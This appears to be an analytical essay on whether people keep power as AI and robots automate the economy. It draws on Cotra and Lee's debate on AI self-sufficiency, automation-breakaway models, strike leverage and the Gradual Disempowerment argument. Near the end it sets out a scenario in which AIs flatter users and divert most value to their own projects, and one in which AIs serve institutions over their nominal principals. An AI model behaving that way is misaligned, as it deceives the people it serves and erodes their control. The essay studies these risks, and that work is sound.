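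*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) gives a formula that suggests how many jobs would still need a person as automation advances. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job consists of τ essential tasks drawn at random, the chance that the job still needs a person is 1 − β^τ. With twenty tasks to a job, 64% of jobs would still need someone when 95% of tasks are automated, and 18% would at 99%. The last few per cent of tasks therefore matter a great deal, although hard tasks probably cluster in particular jobs, which would leave fewer jobs needing a person than the formula implies.

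Lee expects this pattern to last because a specialised machine with a human helper is usually cheaper than a humanoid. Production figures support him so far. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, reports that in 2025 the country made 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots, most of them fixed, single-purpose machines.

Collier raised the related difficulty that chip making is valuable enough for companies to automate every step, but it relies on thousands of suppliers, some of which have much less reason to automate. Cotra's answer to both difficulties is general-purpose robotics. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but a single kind of training on varied text later produced programs that could write code, hold a conversation and answer history questions. She expects the same to happen with physical work, so nobody would have to design a special robot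 for crawling under floors. If she is wrong, the scattered jobs seem to be the strongest reason to expect a long delay, because each would need its own solution.

### Routes without robots

Neither thinks that humanoid robots are the only way machines could keep going without people. Cotra can imagine very capable AIs directing people and robots in biology laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These might make mines, chip plants and robot hands unnecessary, in which case the calculations about robot numbers would no longer apply.

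Lee had argued earlier that the human hand may have a permanent advantage over steel and plastic, since a cut finger heals. Aircraft outdo birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra replied that if biology is the better technology, AIs might adopt it before robots catch up. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades to develop. This part of the dispute is about how quickly an intelligence greater than any human's could invent something new, which production figures can't settle. Cotra said she found it hard to put a very low limit on the probability.

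### Weaker milestones

Full self-sufficiency would come late, and Cotra expects weaker milestones to be more useful to governments. A weaker milestone has to specify how many people the AIs still need, how skilled those people must be, and how long the AIs could manage without them. A system that needs a thousand chip engineers every day is very different from one that needs ten million untrained people with earpieces, or one that could run for five years without anyone.

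Current estimates of how many people AI systems need to keep running are guesses. Cotra thinks today's systems need tens of millions. She finds it plausible that robots could one day reduce this to thousands, but Lee does not, because the jobs are scattered. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of production, from power stations to chip plants, and count how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

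Later in 2026, again in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed three milestones based on how much output a sector would lose without people. Farming would lose all its output, because tractors can't plough without people. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone could produce anything, even very slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would do more harm than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner can only hinder the computer. After adequacy, people are no longer needed for a sector to produce something, but they remain useful until supremacy.

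Adequacy is weaker than self-sufficiency as Cotra defined it. Suppose the world's plants make ten million AI chips a year with people and could make one million without them, and each chip lasts five years. After everyone died, the number of working chips would fall from 50 million to 5 million. If 5 million were enough to run the plants, the number would stay there, and the AIs would survive but not grow.

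Cotra judged that AI had not yet reached adequacy even in AI research, which needs no robots. If agents replaced every researcher, she expected that they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she wasn't certain. This fits OpenAI's figures for October, when its agents needed help with more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Nobody is likely to notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would run the removal test by handing its research to machines that could only just manage it.

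### Customers and savers

Even if machines could do all the physical work, the economy might still depend on people's money. A common objection to full automation is that nobody would earn the wages to buy what the factories make. This is a good objection to an individual company's plans. A firm that builds data centres expecting households to pay for AI services will fail if those households lose their incomes first.

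The need for customers is a weaker objection to automation as a whole, because customers don't have to be wage earners. The owners of machines can spend what the machines earn, and governments can tax those earnings and share them out. Firms can also sell to each other. A mine could sell quartz to a chip plant, the plant could sell chips to a data centre, and the data centre could sell planning and design to the mine. This trade doesn't need households as customers, although real firms are a long way from trading only with each other. In Moravec's scenario, robotic industries price people out of the market, so they evidently have other customers.

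The other financial need is for savings. Automation takes investment, and some of the money comes from what workers put aside. Edhan and Hellman ask when it could do without that money. They call the point *automation breakaway*, and define the surplus that marks it as

B = sₖYₖ + sₐYₐ − T

Yₖ is the income from physical capital such as buildings and equipment, and Yₐ is the income from *artificial labour*, meaning AI and robots that do the work of employees but that somebody can own and multiply like other equipment. sₖ and sₐ are the fractions of each income that the owners save. T is the smallest investment needed to maintain all this equipment and extend automation at the required pace. Breakaway happens when B is at least zero, so that income from the machines can pay for more machines.

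Machines doing much of the work is a separate condition from machines being able to keep going without people, and either can come first. Two hypothetical economies each produce £100 billion a year. In both, physical capital earns £30 billion, work by people or machines earns the other £70 billion, and everyone saves a fifth of their income.

| | Mostly automated | Mostly human |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' share of pay for work | 80% | 30% |
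| Income of capital and artificial labour | £86bn | £51bn |
| Saving from that income | £17.2bn | £10.2bn |
| Investment required (T) | £19bn | £9bn |
| Surplus (B) | −£1.8bn | £1.2bn |

In the first economy, machines do most of the work, but automation would stall without the £2.8 billion that the remaining workers save. The second has already reached breakaway, because extending automation is cheaper there. It could do without its workers' savings, even though those workers still do most of its work.

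Edhan and Hellman also find that automation can help finance itself even when it makes the economy less productive. Suppose the first economy replaces more workers with machines that are slightly worse at the job. Output falls to £99 billion, but the machines' share of pay rises to 85%. Saving from capital and artificial labour goes up from £17.2 billion to about £17.7 billion, because income has moved from workers to the owners of machines. This strengthens breakaway if the change adds less than £0.5 billion to the investment required.

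Breakaway can also fail after it has begun. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating a given share of tasks is inversely proportional to the share not yet automated. Going from 80% to 90% automation halves the remaining share and so doubles the cost of the next step, unless the required pace slows. If the machines' earnings don't grow fast enough to cover this cost, automation will need outside savings again, perhaps when workers have much less to save.

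These results are theorems about a simplified economy, and Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any real country is to breakaway. They assume in effect that everything produced finds a buyer, so the model cannot settle the question about customers. It also includes owners, who collect the machines' income and decide how much to reinvest. If everyone died, there would be no owners and no savings, but Cotra's self-sufficient population would not need them, because its robots could take quartz to the chip plant without anyone paying for it. An economy past breakaway might still need people for repairs, and without them it could fail the first time a power line fell that its robots couldn't mend.

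## Whether being needed gives people power

If an economy still needed people to repair its power lines, those people would have some bargaining power, provided they could refuse the work and were hard to replace quickly. Without those conditions, being needed gives people very little power. Enslaved people in the American South grew the cotton that the region's wealth depended on, but they had no say in how the region was run.

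### Power and dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson wrote the standard account of how need turns into power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling anybody simply "powerful", since a person may dominate one neighbour and obey another. He treated power as a feature of the relation between two parties, A and B, each of which can be a person or a group. A's power over B is the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. He then writes

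Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

where Pab is A's power over B and Dba is B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can supply or withhold. It falls with how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, after counting what the alternatives would cost. Emerson left the exact formula for dependence to experiment. The equality between power and dependence is his premise, and he did not measure it.

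A's *power advantage* is A's power over B minus B's power over A (Pab − Pba). It can be zero even when A and B depend heavily on each other and so have a great deal of power over each other.

Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and will probably take turns. Then a third child arrives and makes friends with A but not with B. B is as keen to play as before and just as good at it, but A now has someone else to play with. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without either of them understanding why. A machine that can do the work similarly gives an employer an alternative to the worker.

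In the theory, B can restore the balance in four ways. B can lose interest in what A offers, as a worker with savings worries less about losing her job. B can find another source, such as a second employer. B can make A want more from the relation, typically by giving A status, which is easy to give. Or B can cut off A's alternatives, as workers do when they form a union so that the employer can't replace one with another. This last method works less well against machines. A union can stop its members from replacing one another, but it can't recruit a machine, so it has to bargain for rules about installing them.

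People in a weak position may also change their values until giving in stops hurting. Emerson calls this *cost reduction* and distinguishes it from balancing power, because it leaves the imbalance unchanged. People's contentment with a system is therefore poor evidence that they have any power over it.

He also asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He thought scarcity was decisive. A system may depend on a function without the people who perform it having any power over the system, as with the couriers who deliver meals for an app.

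### What a strike threat is worth

Suppose a telephone company would lose $10 million a day without its operators and would take 30 days to replace them. The operators can threaten to walk out together, which would cost the company $300 million. If they ask for a pay rise that costs $20 million, the company would be wise to agree.

The company then buys machines that can cover nine-tenths of the work, so a day without operators costs only $1 million. It also simplifies the remaining work until replacements take three days to find and train. The threat is now worth

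$10 million × (1 − 0.9) × 3 = $3 million

and the company would rather have the strike than pay for the rise. Either change alone would have left the operators with a threat worth $30 million.

Workers can lose their leverage while all of them are still employed on the same wages, so the loss would not appear in employment figures. The machines that could replace them need not be running, as long as the company could switch them on when a strike began.

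AT&T's real operators were in a similar position in the 1980s. When nearly 700,000 telephone workers walked out in 1983, callers who wanted an operator had to wait, but most calls went through smoothly because people dialled them directly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US phone union hopes for new strike talks soon*. In 1986, 155,000 workers went on strike. The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T appears to hold upper hand in labor dispute* reported that 90% of long-distance calls were automated and that the company had sent more than 10,000 managers to stand in for 36,000 operators. An analyst told the paper that a strike of less than 30 days would not affect AT&T.

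The Harvard Crimson reported that AT&T handled about 33 million calls a day and normally had 24,000 operators on duty on a Monday. If each manager handled as many calls as an operator, about 1.9 million calls a day, or 6% of the total, would have gone unanswered.

The strikers of 1983 still had some leverage because they did other work that machines could not do. Cabins (2010), in *The Line You Have Reached... Disconnect It!*, a partisan account of that strike, argues that the clerical workers hurt the company most. A court-ordered break-up of AT&T was months away and had created a mass of paperwork. After 22 days the company dropped its demand that workers pay up to a quarter of their basic medical costs, but it gave no guarantee against layoffs. APWU (2025), the American postal workers' union, gives some of the credit to Hurricane Alicia, which struck Texas in the second week and left managers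 with more repairs than they could handle. It also counts job security among the strikers' gains, which Cabins denies. In Dissent's *Work & Technology in Telephone*, a telephone worker recalled an earlier strike that the workers lost, though they had started it confident in their skills. He blamed new technology for part of the decline in their jobs and union strength over the next decade.

Samsung's chip workers have recently had much more success. In May 2026, after weeks of strike threats, they won a bonus worth 10.5% of the company's annual operating profit. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, reports that the company expected a profit of about 300 trillion won for the year. The bonus pool would then be 31.5 trillion won, including about 600 million won ($400,000) for each worker in the memory division.

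A month later, news broke that Samsung plans to run its chip plants without staff by 2030. The company has begun sharing live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, and feeding the data to an AI system that will control the plants. Suppliers can already diagnose some faults without sending a technician. Saleem presents the plan as a way to break the union's leverage, but he doesn't quote Samsung saying so, and chip makers have many other reasons to automate. The workers would lose their leverage whatever Samsung's motive. The bonus agreement runs until 2035, so if Samsung meets its target, the workers will depend on the contract for their bonuses for the last five years, when they can no longer stop production.

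Other Korean unions followed with their own demands, including protection against AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). It makes sense for unions to ask for this protection while a strike can still do some damage.

An unmanned plant also needs somebody to build it. Chen (2026), in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*, reports that a strike by concrete mixer drivers disrupted work on new plants for Samsung and SK Hynix. Automation can even increase the leverage of the workers who remain. If the telephone company's machines depended on ten technicians whom nobody could replace for a month, those ten could make the threat that once required the whole workforce.

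### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from one employer to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
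3. If the systems rely on people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, probably for good, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

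This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Firms and states that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't, as Butler's mill owner would if he refused the better loom.

Wages have made up about 60% of American economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. People earn money because their work is useful, and firms make what people will spend that money on. If AI did the work, strikes would lose their force and firms would have less reason to make things for people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might grow richer while having less and less say in what the economy does, or they might be unable to afford land and energy, as Moravec expected.

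Culture has depended on people because people had to hold and spread its ideas. A movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could outlive the people it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small. The example also supports their claim only weakly, since Sydney spread through people who found it worth writing about.

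The *state* has needed taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced to. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and machines could do much of the policing and fighting. If the government made up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend more on the state while the state depended less on them. By Emerson's equations, both changes would give the state more power over its citizens.

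David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them.

Step 3 is the crux because votes, property and law might keep working after people were no longer needed. It therefore matters whether being needed was what protected people. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* lists several reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing, including that advanced AI may help to solve it and that the outcome might not be so bad. None of those reasons addresses whether being needed protected people, but there is historical evidence on that question.

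### Coal and oil

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal helped make Europe democratic. Coal went from the mine to the railway to the dock, and workers at any point could cut off a country's energy. Miners also worked underground, where managers could not easily watch them. Mitchell thinks the power to cut off energy helped workers win the vote, unions and welfare. Oil required fewer workers for the energy it supplied, and its owners could reroute it by another pipeline or tanker. In his account, American planners encouraged Europe to switch to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the miners.

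The British miners' record suggests that their power depended more on whether the country had alternatives than on how much it needed coal. In the winter of 1973–74, when oil was scarce and expensive, they stopped working overtime and then struck. The government put industry on a three-day week, called an election and lost it. When the miners struck again in 1984, another government had stockpiled coal at the power stations and arranged to burn more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike failed after a year. Coal was still Britain's main source of electricity, so the country still needed miners, but it could now manage longer without them.

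Oil workers have sometimes had the same power. Strikes in the Iranian oilfields in late 1978 stopped most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah. Norway, which mined hardly any coal, gave the vote to all men in 1898 and to women on the same terms in 1913. Mitchell's mechanism probably helped miners where they were well placed to use it, but it can't be the main reason that people everywhere got the vote.

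### Armies and the vote

A state that needs a mass army has a reason to offer its soldiers something in return. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, the last year of the First World War, in which many of its soldiers had fought without the right to vote. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after drafting men who were too young to vote to fight in Vietnam.

But Prussia conscripted men from 1814 and still gave richer taxpayers more weight in its elections until 1918. Black Americans served in both world wars while southern states kept most Black residents from voting. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893, though nobody proposed to conscript them.

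The decline in states' need for soldiers is a closer parallel to the question about AI. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers over four centuries and found that railways made mass armies practical and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France had phased out conscription by 2001, and neither country took the vote away from anyone. Rights can evidently outlast a need that helped to win them, but this is only a partial test of step 3, because both governments still needed their citizens' taxes and labour.

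### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues use the *rentier state* as a precedent for a state that can do without its citizens' taxes. A rentier state gets most of its income from abroad, usually from oil, so its rulers don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, write that monarchs or a few oligarchs often control mineral-rich economies, and that these economies tend to have poor records on democracy. They give Norway as a counterexample, since it puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

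A simple comparison between oil states and other states can mislead, because many oil states were autocracies before anyone found the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, some of them from the nineteenth century, to test whether relying more on oil and minerals made them less democratic than they would otherwise have been. They found that it generally did not, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

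Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the same data show oil wealth hindering transitions to democracy after the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over the industry in that decade. This is a good reply, because the theory concerns money that reaches the government. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), found that relying on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no noticeable effect on existing democracies. Norway, which was an established democracy when it found oil, fits this pattern.

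On this evidence, a government that stops needing its citizens' taxes tends to keep the political system it already has. This is bad for people who live under an autocracy and mildly reassuring for everyone else. But oil-rich rulers still need clerks, police officers and soldiers, whereas AI might replace all of these as well as taxpayers.

### Officials who refuse orders

Jordan Fisher is particularly worried about the loss of those clerks and soldiers. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025) lists dozens of "implicit guardrails" that work only because institutions have people in them. Employees can quit, refuse an order or tell a reporter. A committee that is supposed to oversee a powerful official relies on someone in his office to report what he is doing, and a fully automated ministry would have nobody to do that.

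He says Stanislav Petrov, his best-known example, saved the world in 1983 by refusing to launch nuclear weapons. But Petrov was monitoring a Soviet warning system and had no weapons to launch. When the system reported American missiles, he correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors. His case is a good argument for having a sensible person on duty, but he didn't refuse an order.

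Two cases from the end of the Cold War are closer to what Fisher has in mind. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, and the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building where the coup's opponents had gathered. The coup collapsed within days. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and the troops went in. A government needs its soldiers as a group, so it can survive one general's refusal much more easily than a whole unit's.

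Fisher assumes that AI soldiers would obey every order. Developers could instead train them to refuse to fire on civilians, which would restore part of this check on rulers. The developers, or whoever instructed them, would then decide which orders the machines refused.

### Enslaved people

Being needed is not enough to give people power. In 1860 there were nearly four million enslaved people in the United States. Most of the field workers among them grew cotton, which made up more than half of the country's exports. The planters could not have done without these workers, yet the workers had very little power.

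Emerson's equations can account for planters' power over the enslaved people they needed, because the equations include dependence in both directions. A planter who could whip people or sell their children controlled things that mattered more to them than anything he wanted from them mattered to him. Slave patrols and the law removed their alternatives by returning those who ran away. So although planters depended heavily on enslaved people, enslaved people depended far more on planters not to use violence against them.

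Plantation slavery counts much more strongly against the simple version of the premise, that systems serve the people they rely on, because plantations relied on enslaved people but served their owners. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on people, but they argue that this reliance gave people some influence and that systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Slavery in the Americas lasted for more than three centuries, so that collapse can take a very long time.

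Caribbean slavery suggests that life can get very bad even for people who are needed. On many sugar plantations, more enslaved people died than were born, and the planters bought replacements from the slave ships. The planters needed workers as a group, but that didn't protect any individual worker as long as the ships kept coming.

People may even be coerced because they are needed. Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, free workers could demand high wages or leave to farm for themselves, so landowners there had the most to gain from tying them down by force. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), scarcity encourages coercion by making each worker's output more valuable, but also discourages it by giving workers better options if they escape.

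During the Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people escaped to the Union army's lines, and about 180,000 Black men served in that army. W. E. B. Du Bois called this a general strike in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). The South had needed enslaved people's labour just as much in 1860, but they could withdraw it only once the war gave them somewhere to run.

### What else leverage requires

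People who could each withdraw their labour still have to do it together. Samsung's largest union lost its majority status within weeks of winning the bonus because so many members left, according to Fan (2026) in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*. The chip plants needed their workers as much in June as in May, but the workers were less able to act together. Organising would be harder still in Cotra and Lee's earpiece society. If people also mainly talked to each other through the earpieces, the AI in charge could interrupt a strike while they were planning it.

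The threat to withdraw must also be credible, so people must be able to hold out longer than the system can. The telephone workers' union said in 1986 that it had "millions of dollars" in its strike fund. Even if that meant ten million, it would have come to only about $65 for each striker. People who get their food, heat and medicine from the system they are threatening to stop may not last even a week. Most of humanity would be in that position if AI ran farms and power stations, even if AI still needed people to maintain them.

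Finally, being needed doesn't protect people from force. Fisher cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's population and weakened the country so badly that a Vietnamese invasion overthrew them. He concludes that even the cruellest ruler has to support his people to support himself. The overthrow of the Khmer Rouge supports his point, but it came too late to protect the people they had killed.

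Duvenaud expects people's protection from force to weaken. In his interview with Wiblin, he argued that people without jobs would have a lot of time to protest and block roads. Governments have had to let people move freely so they could get to work, and he thinks they would crack down without that reason. Wiblin remarked that it would be odd for people to lose their political power because they had become such effective activists. People who weren't needed would still have some power because they could cause disruption, but a government with enough automated police could take that power away without losing anything it relied on.

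### Labour's share of income

The *labour share*, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is one possible measure of how much leverage they have left. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, which looks like a steady loss of importance.

A falling share need not mean falling pay, however. Autor and Kausik start from the identity

w = λ(Y/L)

where w is the average hourly wage, λ the labour share, Y total output and L the hours people work. Suppose workers produce $100 an hour and receive 60% of it, or $60. If automation raises output to $120 an hour and cuts their share to 55%, they receive $66. Whether wages rise depends on whether output grows fast enough to make up for the smaller share. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling both capital and labour doubles output, the share that gives the highest wage depends only on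 the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they examined. By their reckoning, its decline accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

They caution that this holds only if the share falls because of better technology or more capital. If it falls because firms have gained the power to overcharge customers or underpay staff, wages fall too. The estimate is also sensitive to how they set up the model. In its simplest form, a 1% rise in the labour share changes wages by (1 − λ ln k)%, where λ is the labour share and k is dollars of capital per hour of work. With $230 of capital per hour and a share of 62%, wages fall by about 2.4%. Measuring capital in hundreds of dollars would turn this into a rise of about 0.5%, unless other parts of the model changed to compensate. The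 16% is therefore much less certain than the general point that pay and the labour share can move in opposite directions.

Neither of them measures need. Suppose that workers receive 10% of income in two economies. In the first, output is

Y = K^0.9 × L^0.1

where K is capital, so output falls to zero if everybody stops working. The second is Restrepo's economy after AGI, where labour and computing power add together, and there output falls by only 10%. The labour share is the same in both, although one economy would collapse without people and the other would hardly notice. Autor and Kausik's own estimate of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States implies an economy of the first kind, in which nothing gets made without people however small their share, though no data come from anywhere near that extreme.

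Kulveit and colleagues would like governments to track other figures, such as AI's share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These would show how much machines were doing, but not what would happen if people stopped working. The calculation for the telephone operators depends instead on what each day without them would cost and how many days it would take to replace them. A union could estimate both for its own members every year, and would see its leverage shrinking while all its members still had their jobs.

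## Whether people can control systems that do not need them

People can control a system that does not need them if they hold votes, property or legal rights that somebody will enforce, or if the machines do what people want. All of these kinds of control exist today. But most people who have votes or property are also needed, or have relatives who are, so there is little evidence of how long such control would last if people were not needed.

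### Votes

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter works. Most British pensioners have no job, so they cannot put pressure on the government by going on strike. Yet since 2011 governments of both main parties have raised the state pension almost every year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and ministers are afraid of losing their votes. If a minority of voters can achieve this, a country where nobody worked could presumably vote itself an income.

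Pensioners, however, have allies whom the state needs. Workers provide its labour and taxes, and they want it to pay pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If the state needed nobody's work, voters would have no such allies.

Votes also work only if officials carry out the result. If police and ministries were automated, the outcome would depend on whom the machines obeyed. A government they still obeyed could lose an election and ignore the count, and a general strike would not hurt it.

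### Living on property

Retirees live on savings and rents without working, and few people think of them as powerless. Perhaps everyone could live that way if people owned the machines. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, sets out the economics in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, competition between AIs that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever is left at more than 50%. If AIs earned £70 billion in an economy of £100 billion and capital earned the rest, a 60% tax on the AIs would still leave people with £72 billion.

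Some owners have kept their property long after anyone needed them. The Grosvenor family acquired much of what is now Mayfair through a marriage in 1677 and still owns land there, though London does not need the family to function. The law that protects the family's land also protects the property of people the country relies on, so a government could not easily seize the land without alarming them. If no owner were needed, that protection would be weaker. It might not disappear, because firms run by machines would also benefit from courts that enforce contracts, and the same rules could protect human owners.

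Owners without leverage have sometimes fared much worse. In 1942 the United States government forced more than 110,000 people of Japanese descent out of their homes on the West Coast, and many lost farms and shops or sold them for very little. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. In Hawaii, which Japan had attacked, people of Japanese descent made up over a third of the population, but the army detained fewer than 2,000 of them, partly because the islands could not run without their labour. Racial hostility and pressure from rival farmers also contributed to the removal on the coast, and Hawaii was already under martial law.

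Jan Kulveit, replying under Davidson's essay, wrote that Americans and Britons think of property rights as very stable, though these rights depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson answered that property rights already depend entirely on the state, so he could not see why the end of wages would make things worse. One answer in the same discussion is that theft does less damage to people who can still earn. A worker who loses her savings will still be paid next month, but a pensioner may have nothing left if she loses her pension.

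Even secure property may not preserve influence. Suppose people own half of all wealth, and it grows at 5% a year because they spend some of the income. Automated companies own the other half, reinvest everything and grow at 10%. After thirty years people are more than four times as rich, but their share has fallen from 50% to about 20%. Davidson replies that AIs could invest on people's behalf as skilfully as anyone else. That would equalise the returns, but people's wealth would still grow more slowly because they would need to spend some of their returns on living expenses.

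His argument also applies only to people who own something. He acknowledges that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and that the end of wages would concentrate economic power among them. Another of Davidson's critics pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in the leading AI companies. That has changed somewhat since Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026.

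### A tax on tokens

People without capital would need a share of the machines' income, which governments could collect in tax. They could not go on relying on taxes on wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise as a share of national output:

maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of income, a government can raise at most about 46% of output from them. If workers receive 10%, it can raise at most 9.5%.

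Irwin and colleagues propose research on a *token tax*, a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. Tokens are the words or parts of words that language models process, and AI companies often bill customers by the token. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI rather than the country where the model runs, so countries without large data centres would benefit too.

An AI company might under-report its tokens, so the firms that rent out the computers would have to check. They would first test the reported count from outside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's inner workings. These checks would miss anyone who runs a model on their own machines, a problem Irwin and colleagues list as unsolved. They also discuss objections that the tax could discourage innovation, that countries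 with powerful AI industries could block it, and that a tax on computing operations might be better.

The tax would apply only to final customers, so that it would not distort trade between businesses. If businesses bought $80 of every $100 of tokens, a 10% tax would raise only $2. If machines mostly traded with each other, the tax could cover only a small part of what AI did.

The larger difficulty is that a token tax replaces the money workers used to supply but not the political leverage they had from supplying it. Irwin and colleagues compare a state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, and want governments to pass the tax while they still have reasons to look after citizens. Passing it early would help only if later governments kept the tax and spent the revenue on the public.

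Davidson suggests a way to give people an income that doesn't depend on a new decision by the state every year. The state would use AI taxes to give everyone a sum that they must invest, and would let them spend only the returns. With £250,000 each and a return of 4%, people would receive £10,000 a year without further public spending. Like the retiree, they would have something to live on for as long as the state respected their accounts.

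### Law

One person could not fight off everyone else combined, yet most people in well-run countries do not expect others to rob them. They can rely on courts and police even if they are useful to no one. People living among much more capable machines could have the same protection if the law bound those machines or their owners.

Law has already restrained some very capable companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the U.S. government intervened twice within about five weeks that summer to restrict or delay access to leading AI models. The companies wanted to sell their models, so these interventions meet the definition of control against resistance.

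The public had little part in these decisions. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about one of Anthropic's models to the Treasury Secretary, and describes decisions made through improvised channels without a clear framework. Amazon had a say because it could reach a senior official. Law gives control first to the people who can get laws written and enforced, and others share that control only if they have some power over those people, such as a vote.

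### AI that does what people want

Votes, property and law would be safer if the machines that ran ministries, banks and courts faithfully did what people wanted. Researchers call such systems *aligned*. Davidson thinks alignment removes most of the danger that Kulveit and colleagues described in *Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of their argument depend on either misaligned AI or the concentration of power in a few people.

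He argues that a few dozen politicians and executives would control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment were solved, they would have truthful assistants far cleverer than themselves to warn them that they were about to lose control. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and they would have every reason to. So he cannot see how they would be disempowered, although everyone else might be. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

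Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means carrying out what humanity would want on careful reflection, he agrees with Davidson. If it means doing what the developer wants and approves of, he thinks the danger remains, because the AIs in an institution would serve the institution and not the people nominally in charge of it. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a lot of say in the customs duties their officers collected, and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he no longer decides what happens to the money.

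Another reader objected that English kings lost power by force, not gradually and quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled when a rival invaded. The correction is fair, and it makes the analogy a poor guide to how a loss of power would begin. It does not affect Kulveit's point that a person can keep a title after losing the power to make decisions.

He also pressed Davidson on whom a government's AIs would obey. If they served the American state in general, its human officials might end up approving whatever the machines proposed, but if they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the machines' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that some might foresee it and accept it anyway in return for a century of wealth and power, and that others would then have to make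 similar bargains to keep up.

Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to pay for films, news and ideas that are good for them. Kulveit thinks culture comes first, because it shapes what people want to buy. He gives the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but influence what Elon Musk thinks.

Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, companies sell AIs that flatter their users because truthful ones are less popular. Competition forces people to use AIs that do a little for them and divert more than 99% of the value to the AIs' own worthless projects, and people tell themselves that this is fine. Davidson still thinks the scenario is unlikely, partly because millions of AI researchers would have years to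 improve alignment while it was happening.

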